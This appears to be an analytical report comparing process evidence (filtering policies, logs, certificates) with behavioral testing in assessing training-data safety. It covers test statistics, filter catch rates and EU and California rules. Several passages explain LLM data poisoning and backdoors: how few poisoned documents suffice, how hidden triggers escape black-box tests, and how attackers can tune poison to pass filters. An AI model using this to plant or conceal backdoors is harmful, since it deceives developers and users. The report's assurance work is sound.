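# Process Evidence and Behavioral Evidence in Assessing Training Data Safety

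## Two kinds of evidence about training data, and what it means to predict failure

Training data are the text, images, code and other material an AI model learns from. A model can pick up faults from them that its developer did not intend and may not notice, so regulators, auditors, customers and developers all have reason to ask whether the data are safe. They can use two kinds of evidence. Process evidence is evidence that a procedure exists and that people followed it, such as a filtering policy, consent records, logs or an audit certificate. Behavioral evidence comes from testing what the trained model outputs, what it reveals and what someone can make it do. Food safety, medical devices and cybersecurity also rely on both kinds, and researchers in those fields can compare assessments with later outbreaks, recalls and breaches.

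A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has complete paperwork, including a forty-page filtering policy, a signed license for every purchased archive, and a log of each filtering run over eighteen months. The log records that the filters examined three billion documents and removed 41 million. An assessor can learn from these records that Larkfield has a procedure and has followed it, but learns less about the model. Nobody at Larkfield knows how many dangerous documents the filters missed, and the log would look the same whether they missed ten or ten million.

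### How a model learns, and what can go wrong

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model work through an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, guessing each next word or word fragment from the ones before. After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right guesses more likely. Fine-tuning comes afterward and uses much smaller datasets, such as example conversations, worked solutions and people's ratings of answers, to shape how the model responds. Developers also use the wider term post-training for this later stage. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of that year's international expert report on AI safety, reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

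Most pretraining text comes from automated copies of the public web. Developers add books, code repositories, scientific papers, licensed archives and text written by other models. Fine-tuning data come from paid writers and raters, users' conversations and other models. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 23,000 years to read a trillion words, so developers leave most of the sorting to automatic filters.

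Four things can go wrong with training data. Poisoning means placing examples in the data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. An attacker might edit web pages that a crawler will later copy. The result may be a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. For example, a coding model might write sound code until a certain phrase appears in the request. Leakage occurs when a model reveals its training data, either by reproducing it (a private phone number, a chapter of a novel) or by showing that a given item was in it. Harmful capability is knowledge or skill that would help someone cause serious harm, such as making a pathogen. Ordinary scientific papers may supply it, so no attacker is needed. Use without consent is a fault in how the developer acquired the material, so a developer that trains on a pirated book has wronged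 the author even if the model never outputs a line of it.

### Records, tests and inspection

Larkfield's filtering log and licenses are process evidence. To get behavioral evidence, an assessor could give the model the first half of a private email from the training set and see whether it supplies the rest, or ask it laboratory questions that normally take a trained virologist to answer.

Data inspection falls between process evidence and behavioral evidence. The assessor examines the dataset itself by search, sampling or matching against lists. The assessor might compare every image with a list of known abuse images, or have people read a thousand documents drawn at random. Inspection tests the dataset that Larkfield's procedure produced, which a log cannot do, but it does not test the model, so it cannot establish what the model learned from the documents that remain.

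Writers on AI auditing group these activities in different ways. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), a plan from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, places training data content under audits of training design and treats evaluations of the AI system as a separate category. It also lists the lack of safety guarantees from behavioral tests as one of the limits of auditing. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025), Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the process as well as the product. One of their reasons, which is hard to dispute, is that auditors have to examine data collection to address problems such as the appropriation of copyrighted work. Another is that an attack on training data can be imperceptible in the final model. But a collection log won't reveal the attack either unless somebody looked at the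 data, so this second reason supports inspecting the data and controlling who can add to it more than it supports keeping records.

### Three grades of process evidence

Records come in three grades of strength. The weakest is a written procedure, the middle is evidence that people followed it over a period, and the strongest is a demonstration that it works. Larkfield's policy alone would put it at the weakest grade, but eighteen months of logs raise it to the middle. To go higher, its staff could add a thousand documents of a known dangerous kind to the incoming data and count how many the filter removed, which would test the filter but not the model.

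*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) surveys older regulation that has the same steps. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write plans for using less of them, but not to carry the plans out. US food safety rules require both a plan and its execution. For juice, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires records from which inspectors can determine whether a firm's safety system is "properly implemented and effective". Still, a plan can be useful even when the law does not require firms to carry it out. In one survey, about 80% of the Massachusetts facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified in planning.

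Evidence at the middle grade is only as reliable as the records behind it, which the firm usually keeps itself. The FDA visited fish processors about once a year in the early years of its rules on safety plans. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the product line the inspector had picked was not running in roughly half of the visits, so the inspector could only review paperwork.

Even an accurate record supports only narrow conclusions. *Training Records and the Limits of Compliance Evidence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), by Thomas Loglisci, a doctoral candidate in education, argues that a record can confirm that a training session took place, who attended and what it covered, but reveals little about how the training works in daily practice. The essay is about training staff, not models, but its reasoning applies to both. It contains no measurements, so the size of the gap between a kept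 record and a working procedure remains an empirical question, and it may well differ between fields.

### What it takes to predict failure

The predictive validity of an assessment is how well its result forecasts later failures that someone recorded independently of it. The records must be independent because an auditor who certifies (formally states) that an organization or product meets a standard, and then also decides what counts as a failure, is unlikely to be proved wrong. Testing predictive validity also requires a comparison group. Massachusetts credited its planning law with part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, a steeper fall than the national average. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many other New England states also beat the average without a comparable law. The 87% fall is therefore much weaker evidence for the law's effect than it would seem without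 that comparison.

A hypothetical example illustrates the usual measures. An assessor examines 1,000 models and flags 240 as unsafe. Two years later, an independent register lists which models failed.

| Assessment | Later failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Passed | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all models that fail, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The catch rate (sensitivity or recall in statistics) is the share of real faults that a filter, test or audit detects, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags, here 180 of 900, or 20%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate. Here it is 3, so a flag is three times as probable when the fault is present as when it is absent. If the ratio were 1, a flag would not change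 the assessor's estimate of the probability of a fault.

The odds ratio compares the odds of failure in two groups. The odds are 60 to 180 among the flagged models and 40 to 720 among those that passed, so the odds ratio is 6. The hazard ratio compares how fast the models in each group fail over time, counting only those that have not failed yet. If flagged models fail at 2% a month and the others at 1%, the hazard ratio is 2.

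Even with an odds ratio as high as 6, three quarters of the flagged models in this example never fail, and 40 of the 100 failures come from models that passed. No one can judge from a single ratio whether such an assessment is good enough, because that depends on the consequences of missed faults and false alarms.

There is hardly any independent register of AI model failures, so researchers often put a known fault into a model and measure whether others can find it. These planted-fault experiments give a catch rate without waiting for an accident. The rate strictly applies only to the kinds of faults the researchers thought to plant.

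Comparing assessments with real failures can mislead, because better firms may both seek certification and fail less. Suppose that 5% of 100 careful developers fail, and 20% of 100 careless ones. Suppose also that 80 of the careful and 20 of the careless obtain a certificate, which changes nothing about how they work. Then 8 of the 100 certified developers will fail, compared with 17 of the 100 uncertified ones. The certificate prevents none of these failures, but it does predict failure, so a customer could sensibly use it to choose between developers. If a law made everyone get the certificate, and the careless could obtain it as easily as the careful, it would no longer distinguish them. Coglianese and Lazer see a use for this kind of self-selection, since where audits are voluntary, inspectors can concentrate on the firms that did not ask for one.

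The other trap has the opposite effect, because closer scrutiny finds more failures. Two models with ten faults each will look very different if testers find eight in one and two in the other. In 2000–01 the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations of its safety planning rules in 44. The department already had inspectors at every plant it oversaw. Nearly all the violations involved an incomplete analysis of hazards, and they were presumably there before the review. A naive comparison would make those plants look worse than the thousands that nobody had reviewed so closely.

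### Rules on management and rules on performance

Regulation theory has a contrast similar to the one between records and tests. Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage they target. Management-based regulation targets planning by requiring firms to analyze their own risks and write procedures to control them. Technology-based regulation prescribes particular equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation sets a result and lets firms decide how to reach it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces this idea back at least to Hammurabi's laws. A regulator enforcing a management rule will mostly collect process evidence, whereas a regulator enforcing a performance rule on AI models would need behavioral evidence.

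In their account, a performance rule is workable, and generally more cost-effective, if the regulator can measure the harmful output cheaply. If firms are much alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can prescribe a technology. Management-based regulation is most justified where output is hard to measure and firms differ widely, as in food processing. Laboratories can test meat for bacteria, but they test a limited number of samples, and perishable meat must sometimes ship before the results arrive. The Department of Agriculture nevertheless added bacterial limits to its planning rules, so performance rules and management-based regulation can work together.

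Management rules can discourage firms from looking for trouble, which is a problem for process evidence. Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that will study its own risks voluntarily only if the expected payoff, E(M), exceeds the cost of planning, C. If the firm has a 10% chance of discovering a saving of $1 million, E(M) is $100,000, and the firm plans if C is lower than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the study turns up a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator then forces the firm to spend $2 million on it, E(M) drops to minus $100,000 and the firm won't do the study voluntarily. A developer that must retrain its model whenever it finds poison in its data faces the same calculation. Larkfield's file could be complete and truthful and still contain no bad news, because nobody had searched for any. In the model, the regulator can correct this by penalizing the failure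 to plan as well as the failure to act, but only if it can tell a serious analysis from a token one.

Coglianese later applied the scheme to AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) starts from the fact that one generative model can serve a vast range of functions, which makes an already varied technology harder to regulate. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) concludes that management-based regulation suits AI best. Coglianese and Crum write that an AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake, but that with general-purpose models the outputs of concern may be too numerous or too hard to define for an outside regulator to monitor. They want developers to run adversarial tests as part of their own risk management and auditors to check the work, because firms may otherwise produce plans only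 as a formality. They cite studies of toxic pollution and foodborne illness, not AI, as evidence that such rules reduce harm.

Their argument is persuasive for a model's harms taken together but weaker for any single fault in the training data, since a regulator who cannot monitor every output may still be able to measure one kind of output well. Coglianese and Lazer allow for this when they note that their analysis can apply separately to the parts of a larger problem. Anyone who has a given set of private emails can easily test whether a model recites them. A backdoor is harder to test for when nobody knows its trigger, because the tester would have to guess the trigger first.

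## What a clean test or a filtering record can prove: the statistics

### Zero failures in n tests

Suppose that testers put 10,000 prompts to Larkfield's model and none of the answers is harmful. The model may still fail sometimes, and elementary statistics puts a limit on how often. Let p be the probability of a failure on any one prompt, and assume that the tests are independent, so that one result does not change the odds of the next. The probability of n tests in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.1%, a clean run of 10,000 would happen about once in 22,000 attempts, so the testers can dismiss that value. By convention they dismiss every p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p they cannot dismiss satisfies

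(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.03%, with 95% confidence. A model at that limit would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million uses. The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The chance that this particular model is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how common bad models are.

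Specialists in drug safety call this the rule of three. They use it, under regulatory requirements, to cap the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful output. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, still allows a harm rate of 0.57%. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would produce no harmful output at all:

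| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A model that fails once in 100 prompts will almost never pass even the small benchmark, but one that fails once in 100,000 will usually pass all three. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to detect frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

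### What the 3/n rule takes for granted

The rule assumes independent tests, but real test sets often contain families of many variants of one prompt. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others, so 25 variants provide less evidence than 25 unrelated prompts. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Larkfield's 10,000 prompts would then count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 0.03% to about 0.1%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result easier to get.

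The rule also assumes that the testers fixed n in advance. If a developer recalculates an ordinary bound after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good enough, a lucky run of results can end the test early, so the stated 95% no longer holds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. It limits the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, which is useful to a developer who has already fixed the known kinds. On records of real sessions with coding agents, this bound was tighter than a standard one that allows only a single check. It assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as real use, or from one that differs in a known way.

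That assumption is often the weakest. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Attack benchmarks should differ from ordinary use, though, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison. Even so, zero failures on one distribution of prompts sets no limit on failures under another unless something links the two.

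Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, show how doubt about whether tests represent real use affects the final figure. They consider a nuclear protection system that has handled 4,603 test demands without failing. If the tests represent real use, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that they do not, and assume the worst case, in which the reliability claim is then false. The total doubt rises from 1% to 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 2%. More tests can shrink the first term but not the second. If the doubt about representativeness were 10%, the total doubt would still be at least 10% after a million clean tests.

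The tests may not include any input that triggers a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a random string of ten lowercase letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so a tester who tried a billion different ones would have about a 1 in 141,000 chance of finding the trigger. The 3/n limit would still be correct for prompts like the tester's, but an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt, and the failure rate on those prompts may be close to 100%.

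Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this into a theorem. Black-box evaluation means judging a model only by its outputs. The theorem compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of test prompts and a larger share δ of prompts in use. The probability that m random tests all miss the trigger is (1 − ε)^m. Whatever method an evaluator uses to estimate the risk in use, the average error for at least one of the two models will be no smaller than

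(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

where L is the extra harm on trigger inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With invented values of 0.01% for ε, 50% for δ, 1 for L and 1,000 tests, the error is at least 0.11, on a scale where the unsafe model's extra risk is 0.5. To have a 95% chance of meeting a trigger that appears in 0.1% of test prompts, the evaluator needs 2,996 prompts, which is the 3/n rule read backward.

Srivastava shows that choosing each prompt based on earlier answers does not help in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered without any pattern. Real triggers may have patterns, and Srivastava does not establish how much a tester could gain by using them.

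Backdoored models can almost never show the planted behavior when the trigger is absent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models that had been through post-training showed it on 0.0% of trigger-free prompts in one evaluation of command-line tasks. On some other trigger-free prompts that more closely resembled the triggering ones, certain models showed the behavior, but in at most 0.06% of samples. At the 0.06% rate, a tester who happened to choose those prompts would need about 5,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, and would then have to recognize it.

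### Sampling a lot and sampling a corpus

Inspecting the data directly avoids the problem of the trigger, because a poisoned document is in the dataset whether or not anyone activates the backdoor. The document can still be hard to find, and food inspectors have long faced the same problem. If a proportion p of the units in a lot is contaminated, n random samples will include at least one contaminated unit with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Sixty samples therefore have a 95% chance of detecting 5% contamination, but only a 6% chance of detecting 0.1% contamination.

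*Microbiological Testing and Performance of Sampling Plans* (Zwietering, 2020) lists as a misconception the idea that any realistic sampling scheme can test for the absence of a pathogen in a batch. This limit on testing is one reason food producers moved away from relying on tests of the finished product. The paper also lists the idea that microorganisms are spread evenly through a batch. A few samples from a consignment made up of several batches may miss the defective one, according to *Sampling for microbiological analysis* by the ICMSF, the international commission that sets out sampling plans for food.

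A random sample can easily miss poisoned documents, because very few can be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in models of several sizes with 250 poisoned documents. In a corpus of 500 million documents, somewhat larger than the 410 million web documents used for pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, that is one document in two million. If reviewers read 100,000 documents at random, the probability that any of them is poisoned is about 5%. To raise it to 95%, they would need to read about 6 million. At a minute per document, that would take one person 34 years, working eight hours every day. If the reviewers recognized only half the poisoned documents they read, they would need to read 12 million to have the same chance of finding one.

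Random reading is therefore close to useless for finding a small number of poisoned documents, but inspectors can use records to choose what to read. Suppose that Larkfield's records show which documents came from pages that any outsider could edit, that these make up 1% of the corpus, and that all 250 poisoned documents are among them. If the inspectors confined the same 100,000 readings to those 5 million documents, their probability of finding at least one poisoned document would be above 99%. They could not get this information about origin from the text itself. The gain depends on the records being right about where the poison could have entered. If it came in through a licensed archive, the inspectors would find nothing.

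### What a filter leaves behind

A program can examine all 500 million documents, which eliminates sampling error, but it can still miss some of the bad ones. How many bad documents the model will see depends on both the filter's catch rate and the number in the corpus. If the corpus contains N bad documents and the filter catches a fraction r of them, (1 − r)N remain. A filter with a 97% catch rate leaves 300 bad documents if the corpus contains 10,000, and 30,000 if it contains a million.

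A count of removals, such as the 41 million in Larkfield's log, does not reveal it either. Suppose half of the removed documents were bad and the rest were false alarms. If the filter caught 99% of the bad documents, there were about 20.7 million to begin with and about 200,000 are still in the corpus. If it caught 80%, there were about 25.6 million to begin with and about 5.1 million are still there.

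The catch rate also depends on the threshold the developer chooses. Many filters score each document and remove those above a threshold, so a lower threshold catches more bad documents but also discards more good ones. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to keep a chosen subject out of a model, used medical text as its target. At one threshold, the filter removed 99% of the medical documents in the test data, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. At the threshold with the best F1 score, a common measure that balances missed documents against false alarms, 15% of the medical documents would have stayed in. With 10,000 bad documents, the first threshold would leave 100 and the second would leave 1,500. An auditor who confirms that Larkfield ran its filter on every document, but does not ask about the threshold, could not tell these two outcomes apart.

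A measured catch rate applies only to documents like those it was measured on. *Deep Ignorance* used a blocklist of 6,178 terms to keep knowledge related to biological threats out of a model. A language model had extracted the terms from scientific papers on the subject. The blocklist flagged any document with at least two of the terms, and its catch rate on a set of labeled documents was 98.0%. But that set consisted almost entirely of scientific papers, and *Deep Ignorance* notes that the same knowledge could appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. The researchers tried to allow for this by having a model rewrite papers in those forms, but the rewritten versions keep the subject matter of the originals.

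They also measured a catch rate of 98.2% on a second set that included ordinary web documents. This offers very little reassurance about unfamiliar material, because the blocklist had already flagged the added web documents, so they could hardly expose a miss.

A filter may miss far more bad documents than its catch rate on familiar kinds suggests. Suppose it catches 98% of bad scientific papers but only 60% of other bad documents. If 10,000 bad documents are split evenly between the two groups, the filter misses 100 papers and 2,000 other documents. Its overall catch rate is 79%, and the 2,100 documents it misses are more than ten times the 200 that a 98% catch rate would imply. An attacker can widen this gap by testing poisoned documents on a similar filter and publishing only those that get through.

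Larkfield could look for unknown kinds of misses by having experts read a random sample of the documents that passed the filter. This check is well worth doing for common faults, which a small sample can reveal. But if 300 bad documents remain among 500 million, the experts would need to read about 5 million to have a 95% chance of finding one. For faults this rare, the check is limited by the same arithmetic as the search for poison.

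### Combining an audit with a model test

An assessor will want to combine audits and tests, because neither is conclusive alone. Under Bayes' rule, the assessor starts with the odds of a fault and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each result. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 developers have a serious fault in their training data. Auditors of the filtering process pass 80% of developers with such a fault and 95% of those without one. Testers of the finished models pass 30% and 95%, respectively.

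| Evidence | Faulty developers remaining | Sound developers remaining | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Passed audit | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| Passed model test | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| Passed both, if independent | 24 | 812 | 2.9% |

The likelihood ratio of a passed audit is 0.80 divided by 0.95, or 0.84, so the audit barely changes the odds. For a passed test, the ratio is 0.32. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by both ratios gives odds of about 0.03, or a probability of 2.9%. For a customer who already has the test result, the audit lowers the probability by only half a percentage point.

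If the fault is a backdoor with an unknown trigger, the test may work much less well. If testers pass 95% of both faulty and sound models, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance of a fault after a passed test is still 10%. A passed audit lowers it to 8.6%, the same as without the test. The audit is still weak, but it is now the only useful evidence. Whether process or behavioral evidence is more informative therefore depends on the fault.

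For the same reason, a high success rate in red-teaming can be worthless as evidence. Kaur describes a procedure that provokes harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. If it provoked none from a particular model, that result would not help an assessor tell whether the model was safe. To weigh a clean result, an assessor needs to know how often safe models pass and how often faulty ones do. The rate for faulty models has to come from trying the procedure on a model known to have the fault. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

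### Shared blind spots

The 2.9% figure assumes that the audit and the test are independent within each group, so that faulty developers who pass the audit are as likely to pass the test as faulty developers who fail it, and likewise for sound developers. If this holds for the sound developers but not the faulty ones, the chance of a fault can be higher or lower. If all 30 faulty developers who pass the test also pass the audit, then 30 pass both instead of 24, and the chance of a fault is 3.6%. This is slightly higher than the 3.4% after the test alone, because the audit catches only faulty developers whom the test would have caught anyway and also fails a few sound ones. If the audit is instead strongest where the test is weakest, as few as 10 faulty developers might pass both, and the chance would fall to 1.2%. Each method's pass rates are the same in all these cases, so an assessor cannot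 work out the combined result from those rates alone.

The overlap can arise because the filter and the test share a source. *Deep Ignorance* built its blocklist from a collection of papers that includes the sources for the questions in WMDP-Bio, the benchmark it then used to measure the model's knowledge of biological threats. This design is sensible for an experiment on whether filtering removes a defined body of knowledge. It would leave a gap in a safety assessment, because a dangerous subject missing from the collection could pass through the filter and also be missing from the test. Larkfield would have the same problem if one team drew up a list of dangerous topics and used it both to write the filtering policy and to choose the test prompts.

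Bloomfield and Littlewood studied this problem for safety-critical software, where assessors often combine evidence about how engineers built a system with tests of the system itself. British assessors used such a two-part argument for the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's numerical examples, each part rests on an assumption with a 10% chance of being false, and gives 90% confidence when the assumption is true. One part alone gives 81% confidence. Adding the second raises this to 89.1% if the chance that both assumptions are false is 1%, as it would be if they were independent. If that chance is 5%, confidence reaches only 85.5%, and if the assumptions always fail together, it stays at 81%. Bloomfield and Littlewood deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about what happens when an assumption is false, but the example shows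 how much the benefit of a second part depends on how often both assumptions fail together.

They also give a reason to expect overlap. Someone who learns that the tests did not represent real use should also trust the specification less, since either error suggests that the engineers did not understand the problem well. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model of a testing argument combined with a mathematical check of the software. In one reasonably plausible example, the second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third. With other inputs, an entirely favorable second argument reduced confidence overall. They take no position on whether this happens in real assessments. They report that independence has proved "extremely elusive" in research on software versions built to fail in different ways.

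Separate teams, topic lists and sources of test material should reduce the overlap, although nobody can calculate by how much. Using different people does not guarantee a reduction. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that for more than a century physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, even though colleagues and rivals were always checking them.

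## What laws and certificates ask for, and what developers disclose

Most current rules on training data require developers to describe their data and procedures, and a few also require tests of the finished model. Most do not require developers to measure how often an audit or a model test catches a real fault, which an assessor needs to know to combine the two.

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest scope. Its Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, such as the one behind a chatbot, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with both articles. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish facts about their training data. Companies can also be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Cloud Security Alliance,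 an industry association, publishes guidelines for auditors of model developers.

| Instrument | What it requires | Kind of evidence | Must a filter work, or only exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | Process | An accurate description is enough |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation of the model, including attempts to provoke harm | Behavioral | Tests may expose a failed filter indirectly |
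| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Standard documentation, copyright safeguards, model evaluations, risk reduction | Process and behavioral | Safeguards must be robust, but there is no required catch rate |
| AB 2013 | A high-level public summary in twelve categories | Process | Developers state whether they cleaned the data, and why |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | A management system with documented data procedures | Process | The company judges effectiveness by measures it chooses |
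| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines (voluntary) | Policies, licenses, logs, records of adversarial tests | Mostly process, some behavioral | Auditors look for effectiveness measures on filters for prompts and answers |

### Duties under the AI Act

Article 53 requires a developer to document how it built the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Under an annex to the Act, the documentation must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected, cleaned and filtered them, and what it did to detect unsuitable sources. All of this is process evidence. The annex sets no minimum catch rate, so Larkfield could comply by describing its filter truthfully, however much the filter missed.

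Developers must write the public summary on a fixed form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* introduced in July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the form has three sections. The first identifies the developer and the model and gives the amount of each type of data as a broad range. The second lists the data sources, including large public datasets, private datasets, user data, text from other models and material scraped from websites. In this section the developer must also name its crawlers (the programs that copy web pages), say when they collected the material and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The third section covers data processing, including the removal of illegal content.

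The summary is due when the model goes on the EU market. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain them. The Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, so it yields little evidence about poisoning or harmful capability.

Article 55 is the part of the Act that calls for behavioral evidence. Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* lists evaluation, risk mitigation and reporting as extra duties for developers of systemic-risk models. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming. If a filter had let through a large body of pathogen research, red-teaming could reveal that the model had learned from it, even if nobody had checked the filter. It would be much less likely to reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The developer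 normally arranges these tests itself, so the regulator receives the developer's account of the results.

The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring that a filter work. Its safety and security chapter lists filtering of training data among the possible safeguards and requires safeguards to withstand attack, but lets developers decide how to demonstrate this. The copyright chapter commits signatories to safeguards against models unlawfully reproducing protected training content, and an assessor would need to test the model to check that. Developers can sign only part of the Code. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) notes that xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed the safety and security chapter but not the transparency chapter.

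Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the datasets behind high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to be representative and as free of errors as possible. An assessor could check this by inspecting the data. But Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028.

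### California's law, the ISO certificate and audit guidelines

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. As Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, it requires developers to disclose twelve categories of information, including the types of data, how the developer acquired them, whether they contain private or copyrighted material, and any cleaning or filtering. Developers have to give the purpose of the cleaning but not its result. OpenAI's disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labelers, but a reader could not tell from it whether a particular book was in the training set.

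Orr also argues that dataset documentation turns an improvised process into a neat story after the fact. If so, a published disclosure is weaker process evidence than a log staff kept while working, because the disclosure leaves out abandoned attempts and changes of mind. Orr proposes that developers explain why they made their choices. This would help people contest them, but an assessor would still not know how much the filter missed.

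ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, concerns the organization more than any one model. A company that follows it writes policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and audits itself. The standard's data controls cover acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation. The company must also evaluate whether its management system is effective, but it chooses what to measure. Larkfield could measure the share of documents that went through its filter, which would be 100%, without measuring the share of dangerous documents that the filter caught. A certifier who found the management system in order could issue a certificate without testing the model.

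The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) treat such a certificate as one of several documents to collect. They also direct auditors to review dataset licenses, contracts with data suppliers and the tracking of consent. For secure development, auditors first compare the developer's model inventory with its training job logs, which makes it harder for the developer to omit an awkward model. They then sample models and look for documents showing that staff followed the procedures. The audit therefore goes beyond checking that a policy exists and provides the middle grade of process evidence.

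The guidelines also call for behavioral testing, and they ask auditors to confirm that adversarial tests took place, that the tests covered poisoning and extraction (making a model give up its data), and that the developer retested models after fixing them. Such confirmation is process evidence about a behavioral test. For filters on prompts and answers, the guidelines also require measures of effectiveness, which brings the audit closer to the highest grade of process evidence.

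### The AI Office's powers and first inquiries

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers under the Act began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers. It can also demand documents and information. Under the Act, the AI Office usually starts with documents. It may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows it to hold a structured dialogue with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to the model.

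The detailed rules for these evaluations entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the European Commission requests access, it must specify the technical means and a deadline, and it may set a minimum speed and volume of use. Speed and volume matter because a tester with a slow connection may not be able to run the thousands of prompts needed to usefully bound the rate of a rare failure. The law firm CMS, describing the draft rules, listed source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure among the things the Commission might require. Its examples did not include the training dataset, so these evaluations seem better suited to producing behavioral evidence than to inspecting data.

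Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access to a model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The last of these grounds gives developers a reason to keep honest records, but not to look for faults they have not found. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

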